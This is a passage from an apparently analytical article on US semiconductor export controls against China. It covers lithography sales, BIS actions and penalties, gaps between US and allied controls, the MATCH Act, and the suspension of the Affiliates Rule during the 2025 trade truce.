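| Dry DUV | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports to China of ASML's three best immersion machines. Chinese orders for the two newest fell to zero, but orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The US and Dutch governments restrict that model only for certain advanced factories, since other factories use it for ordinary chips. It can also make 7-nanometer chips, the generation Huawei uses for its AI processors, though less efficiently. Chinese buyers moved to the best model they could still buy, much as Nvidia's Chinese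 customers had moved from the H800 to the H20.

The committee's remedy is to control every machine that can process 300-millimeter wafers, the size all advanced factories use. Manufacturers could hardly design around that. But most factories making chips of about 90 nanometers or smaller use the same wafers, so the control would also restrict China's production of ordinary chips for cars and appliances. The committee wants that result, though it is a much larger goal than denying China AI chips, so allies have more reason to resist it.

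American controls have held back American companies more than foreign ones. In 2024 the three US toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were on a US restricted list at the time. Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, together more than five times the US total.

The US government also approved some sales to these companies. Two toolmakers applied for 262 licenses to supply SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 149 and denied 27, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. The licenses were very probably for less advanced equipment, which the review policy for SMIC treated leniently. Even so, older machines free up a factory's money and space for better ones.

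### What the Commerce Department did

Dean Ball helped draft the plan as an adviser at the White House science office. In November 2025, four months after the plan was published, he testified to the subcommittee that export controls often still did not cover the specialized components in chipmaking machines.

Members of Congress were still asking for action in February 2026, when John Moolenaar and Brian Mast led a bipartisan letter to the Secretaries of State and Commerce. It urged them to press allies for countrywide controls on all equipment and subcomponents "that China cannot produce indigenously," India Weekly reported. BIS's November 2026 rule does not appear to cover sub-systems either, judging by Morrison Foerster's summary of its changes. Sixteen months after the plan, there is no sign of even a proposed rule on them.

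In April 2026 the department did act against Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, by sending the company's American suppliers "is-informed" letters, the same kind of notice it had used for the H20. The letters halted shipments of tools and materials to two Hua Hong plants, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments* (2026). Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA reportedly all received one.

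Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali was preparing to make 7-nanometer chips in Shanghai, which until then only SMIC could do in China. It aimed to produce several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 and had help from SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker, according to Harici's *US orders chip equipment makers to halt shipments to China's Hua Hong*. McGuire had cited Huali's 7-nanometer work in November 2025 as a reason to put the company on the Entity List, so the letters came at least five months after the first public warning.

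The letters probably slowed Huali down, and they may cost American suppliers billions of dollars in sales. But Hua Hong may be able to replace the missing tools with foreign or Chinese ones, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*. BIS turned similar letters from 2022 into rules for all suppliers later that year, but it does not appear to have done so this time. The letters also targeted particular plants, so they are no substitute for a control on sub-systems, which would apply to every Chinese toolmaker.

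The Commerce Department has not explained why it hasn't acted on the recommendation. One likely and defensible reason is the difficulty of bringing in Japan, because a US-only control would shift sales to Japanese suppliers. Another likely reason is the wish to avoid provoking Beijing during the trade truce, although the Hua Hong letters still went out only weeks before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing.

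### The Applied Materials penalty

BIS has been tougher on companies that break the existing equipment rules. In February 2026 it announced that Applied Materials would pay about $252 million for sending ion implantation machines through its South Korean subsidiary to SMIC without licenses. The penalty was about twice the value of the shipments, the most the law allows.

Whether a penalty of that size deters other companies depends on how often BIS catches violators. If a toolmaker makes a gross profit of roughly half a machine's price, a fine of twice the price makes illegal sales unprofitable on average only when the chance of getting caught is above one in four. The true threshold is probably lower for large public companies, which also have to worry about criminal charges and their reputations. Applied Materials could afford the penalty. China provided 28 percent of its systems and services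 revenue in fiscal 2025, according to TrendForce. That is very roughly $8 billion, and the penalty was about 3 percent of it.

The shipments predated the plan, so the case mostly shows that BIS was willing to finish an old investigation and seek the maximum penalty. A penalty also does not restrict the larger volume of equipment and parts that companies can legally sell to China.

BIS also settled with Cadence, an American maker of chip-design tools, five days after the plan came out. Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties over sales to a Chinese military university. The design tools it sold came under the same export rules as factory equipment.

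### Where allied controls fall short of American ones

Japan and the Netherlands both introduced controls of their own after American diplomacy. In McGuire's comparison, they match the US controls in only one of four areas:

| | United States | Japan and the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used only for advanced chips | Blocked for all of China | Largely the same |
| Other machines for advanced factories | Blocked | Some blocked |
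| Servicing at advanced factories | Americans may not provide it | Mostly allowed |
| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Blocked for most toolmakers, through the Entity List | Allowed, except parts specially designed for controlled machines |

Servicing may be the most important gap, because these machines need constant expert maintenance. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's engineers. If so, a servicing ban would affect production from machines China already has, while a sales ban affects only the growth of production.

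South Korea's position is different because the Foreign Direct Product Rule already covers equipment made there. Since December 2024, BIS has applied the rule to foreign machines that contain any American content or any chip made with American technology. Practically every modern machine contains such a chip. BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea. Washington also has influence over the factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the two companies' standing permission to import American equipment, and it has reportedly replaced that permission with approvals they must renew each year.

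The Trump administration had started asking allies to do more before it wrote the plan. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that officials had met Japanese and Dutch counterparts to discuss stopping Tokyo Electron and ASML engineers from maintaining equipment in China. In an August 2025 trade framework, the European Union said it planned to work with Washington on technology security requirements in line with American ones. The plan called for this kind of promise, but the EU's was general and appeared in a passage about buying American AI chips.

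There is no sign that the administration has used the Foreign Direct Product Rule or secondary tariffs, the two tools the plan suggested, to change allied equipment controls. BIS could apply the rule to ASML and Tokyo Electron by removing their countries' exemption. The Dutch government was still campaigning in late November 2026 to stop Congress from requiring a very similar step, which it would have had little reason to do if BIS had already acted.

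Ball thinks the United States should try diplomacy first and turn to the Foreign Direct Product Rule if diplomacy does not succeed soon. He calls the present arrangement the worst of both worlds because American companies lose sales and China gets much of the equipment anyway. The committee's figures support both points.

### The MATCH Act

Congress may take the decision away from the administration. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give the government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. The Commerce Department would then have to extend US controls to equipment from any country that had not done so, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), a report by China's state news agency. The bill would cover immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already in China,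 according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). It would address two of the main gaps shown in McGuire's comparison.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the bill to the annual defense bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the move an escalation in the US-China rivalry. If the final defense bill keeps the 150-day period and Trump signs it in December, allies would have until about May 2027.

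The Dutch government strongly opposes the bill. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it." He said attaching the bill to the defense legislation had made it much more likely to pass, and that his main priority was getting it removed. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise," according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The Chinese state outlets that carried these remarks have an interest in publicizing quarrels between Western allies, but the remarks were public.

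Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed," and that Europe's were effective and had no leakage. He may well be right about leakage if it means illegal sales, but most of the sales that trouble Washington are legal under Dutch law. Better enforcement in Europe would not settle the argument, which is about what the law should cover.

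The harm to ASML is less certain than the bill's opponents suggest. A Dutch lawmaker called the bill disastrous for the company, which earned 36 percent of its revenue in China in 2024. But Peter Wennink, when he was ASML's chief executive, said that if China were excluded from growth, chipmakers would build the factories elsewhere after perhaps "a temporary hiccup." His argument applies best to chips that customers would buy wherever they were made. It doesn't cover the machines that China buys to stockpile or to become self-sufficient, and ASML would also lose servicing income.

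McGuire supports a similar approach and cites the broad 2022 controls on trade with Russia as a precedent. The United States applied them to foreign-made goods but exempted countries that adopted equivalent controls. Most allies already wanted to punish Russia, however, and the Dutch do not see selling older lithography machines to China in the same way. ASML would probably still have to comply, because its machines contain American parts that it cannot easily replace. The greater risk for Washington is that allied governments do no more than the rule requires and become less willing to share the customer information that BIS needs to enforce it.

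### The 50 percent ownership rule

Subsidiaries, like allies, offer a way around the Entity List. Until September 2025, the restrictions on a listed company did not automatically apply to legally separate companies that it owned. A listed toolmaker could therefore set up an unlisted subsidiary to buy American pumps or lasers that the parent could not. BIS could list the subsidiary once it noticed, but the toolmaker could set up another much faster than BIS could list it.

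McGuire's testimony gives examples of unlisted factories and companies with ties to Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. The committee's sales data also suggest that the delay matters. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam Research's sales to Chinese companies already on a restricted list fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that would be restricted by February 2025 rose by about $2 billion. The committee suspected that newer companies had taken over the work of the restricted ones.

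BIS's answer was the Affiliates Rule, published on September 30, 2025. It applied the Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed companies. The test repeats at each level of ownership. Suppose that A is on the Entity List and the others are not:

| Company | Owners | Restricted under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| B | A owns 60% | Yes |
| C | B owns 50% | Yes, because B counts as restricted |
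| D | A owns 49% | No |
| E | A owns 25%, and another listed company owns 25% | Yes, because the stakes add up to 50% |

A's indirect stake in company C is only 30 percent (60 percent of 50 percent), but the rule still covers C because each owner in the chain holds 50 percent or more of the next company.

The rule was aimed at hidden Chinese subsidiaries, but it almost immediately contributed to a crisis at Nexperia, a well-known Dutch chipmaker. The Chinese company Wingtech, which owned all of Nexperia's shares, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia. On the day BIS published the rule, the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, citing concerns about its management. Dutch court papers later showed that American officials had warned the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive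 to get an exemption. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of basic chips.

The rule also has gaps. It applies only to companies owned by a listed entity, so listing one company does not restrict others with the same parent. An investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen owns the chipmakers SwaySure, PST and PXW and the toolmaker SiCarrier. Putting those four on the Entity List does not restrict a fifth company in the group. If BIS listed the investment company instead, the rule would cover every company in which it held at least half. A listed company could also reduce its stake in a subsidiary to 49 percent and keep control in practice. For that reason, the committee wanted a lower threshold for affiliates of Chinese chip factories.

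The rule also increased the burden on exporters, who had to trace the ownership of customers in a country where records are often incomplete. Applied Materials estimated in October 2025 that the new restrictions would reduce its fiscal 2026 revenue by $600 million, or about 2 percent. A company of its size could tolerate that loss, but the estimate suggests that the rule would have stopped a good deal of trade.

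### The truce

On October 9, 2025, nine days after BIS published the rule, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. The controls would have required licenses even for some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. China copied two American methods by applying the controls to goods made abroad and including a 50 percent ownership test. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff in response.

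Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, 2025, and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from November 10, and China suspended its October controls for the same period. The truce also covered tariffs and soybeans. China promised to make rare-earth licenses easier to get, but its April 2025 controls formally stayed in place.

The American suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026. Four days before that, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule that extended it to January 10, 2027, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The document gives no reason for the extension. China matched it by suspending its own export restrictions on 16 American organizations for another two months. Those restrictions date from April 2025 and are separate from the October controls on rare earths. Xinhua's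 *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes China's decision to the eighth round of trade talks between the two governments. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented the American extension as more time for the truce, which is the natural interpretation because two months is too short to be a new policy.

### Whether the rule was traded away

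Critics say export controls should not be used as a bargaining chip in diplomacy. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that heard Ball and McGuire, made this criticism, according to Citizen Portal's *Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity*. On this view, BIS closed a real loophole, and the White House then reopened it for reasons unrelated to whether Chinese companies were still using it.

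The administration's defenders can reply that the United States got something valuable for suspending the rule. China suspended its October controls, which had threatened car plants, weapons makers and chip factories around the world. The United States gave up a rule that had been in force for about six weeks and can revive it without writing a new one. The rule will return in January unless BIS takes further action.

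Which side is right depends largely on why China acted in October. If the Affiliates Rule provoked the rare-earth controls, the exchange mostly returned both countries to where they had been in September, and the United States gained little by using the rule as leverage. If China had planned the controls anyway, the rule gave the United States something useful to trade. The timing suggests provocation, and Chinese officials complained about the rule at the time. But a licensing system for the world's rare-earth trade takes longer than nine days to draft, so China had clearly prepared at least part of it beforehand. The rule probably affected when China acted and how far it went more than whether it acted at all.

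The rule also loses value as leverage the longer it stays suspended. By January 10, Chinese companies will have had 14 months to sell down stakes or move purchases to companies outside the rule. Each extension makes reviving the rule look more like a new attack than a return to normal. BIS could partly make up for the suspension by listing important subsidiaries one at a time, as it did before the rule. BIS has not yet responded to the public comments on the rule but says it will consider them in future rulemaking, so a revised version is possible.

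On the whole, the critics have the better argument about export controls, though perhaps not about the trade dispute. The threat to cut off rare earths was serious enough to justify concessions, and suspending a new rule was a smaller concession than giving up an established one. But the suspension left a loophole that also weakens the existing limits on sub-systems. BIS relies on the Entity List to keep American parts from Chinese toolmakers, and while the suspension lasts, a listed toolmaker's unlisted subsidiary can still order many of them.
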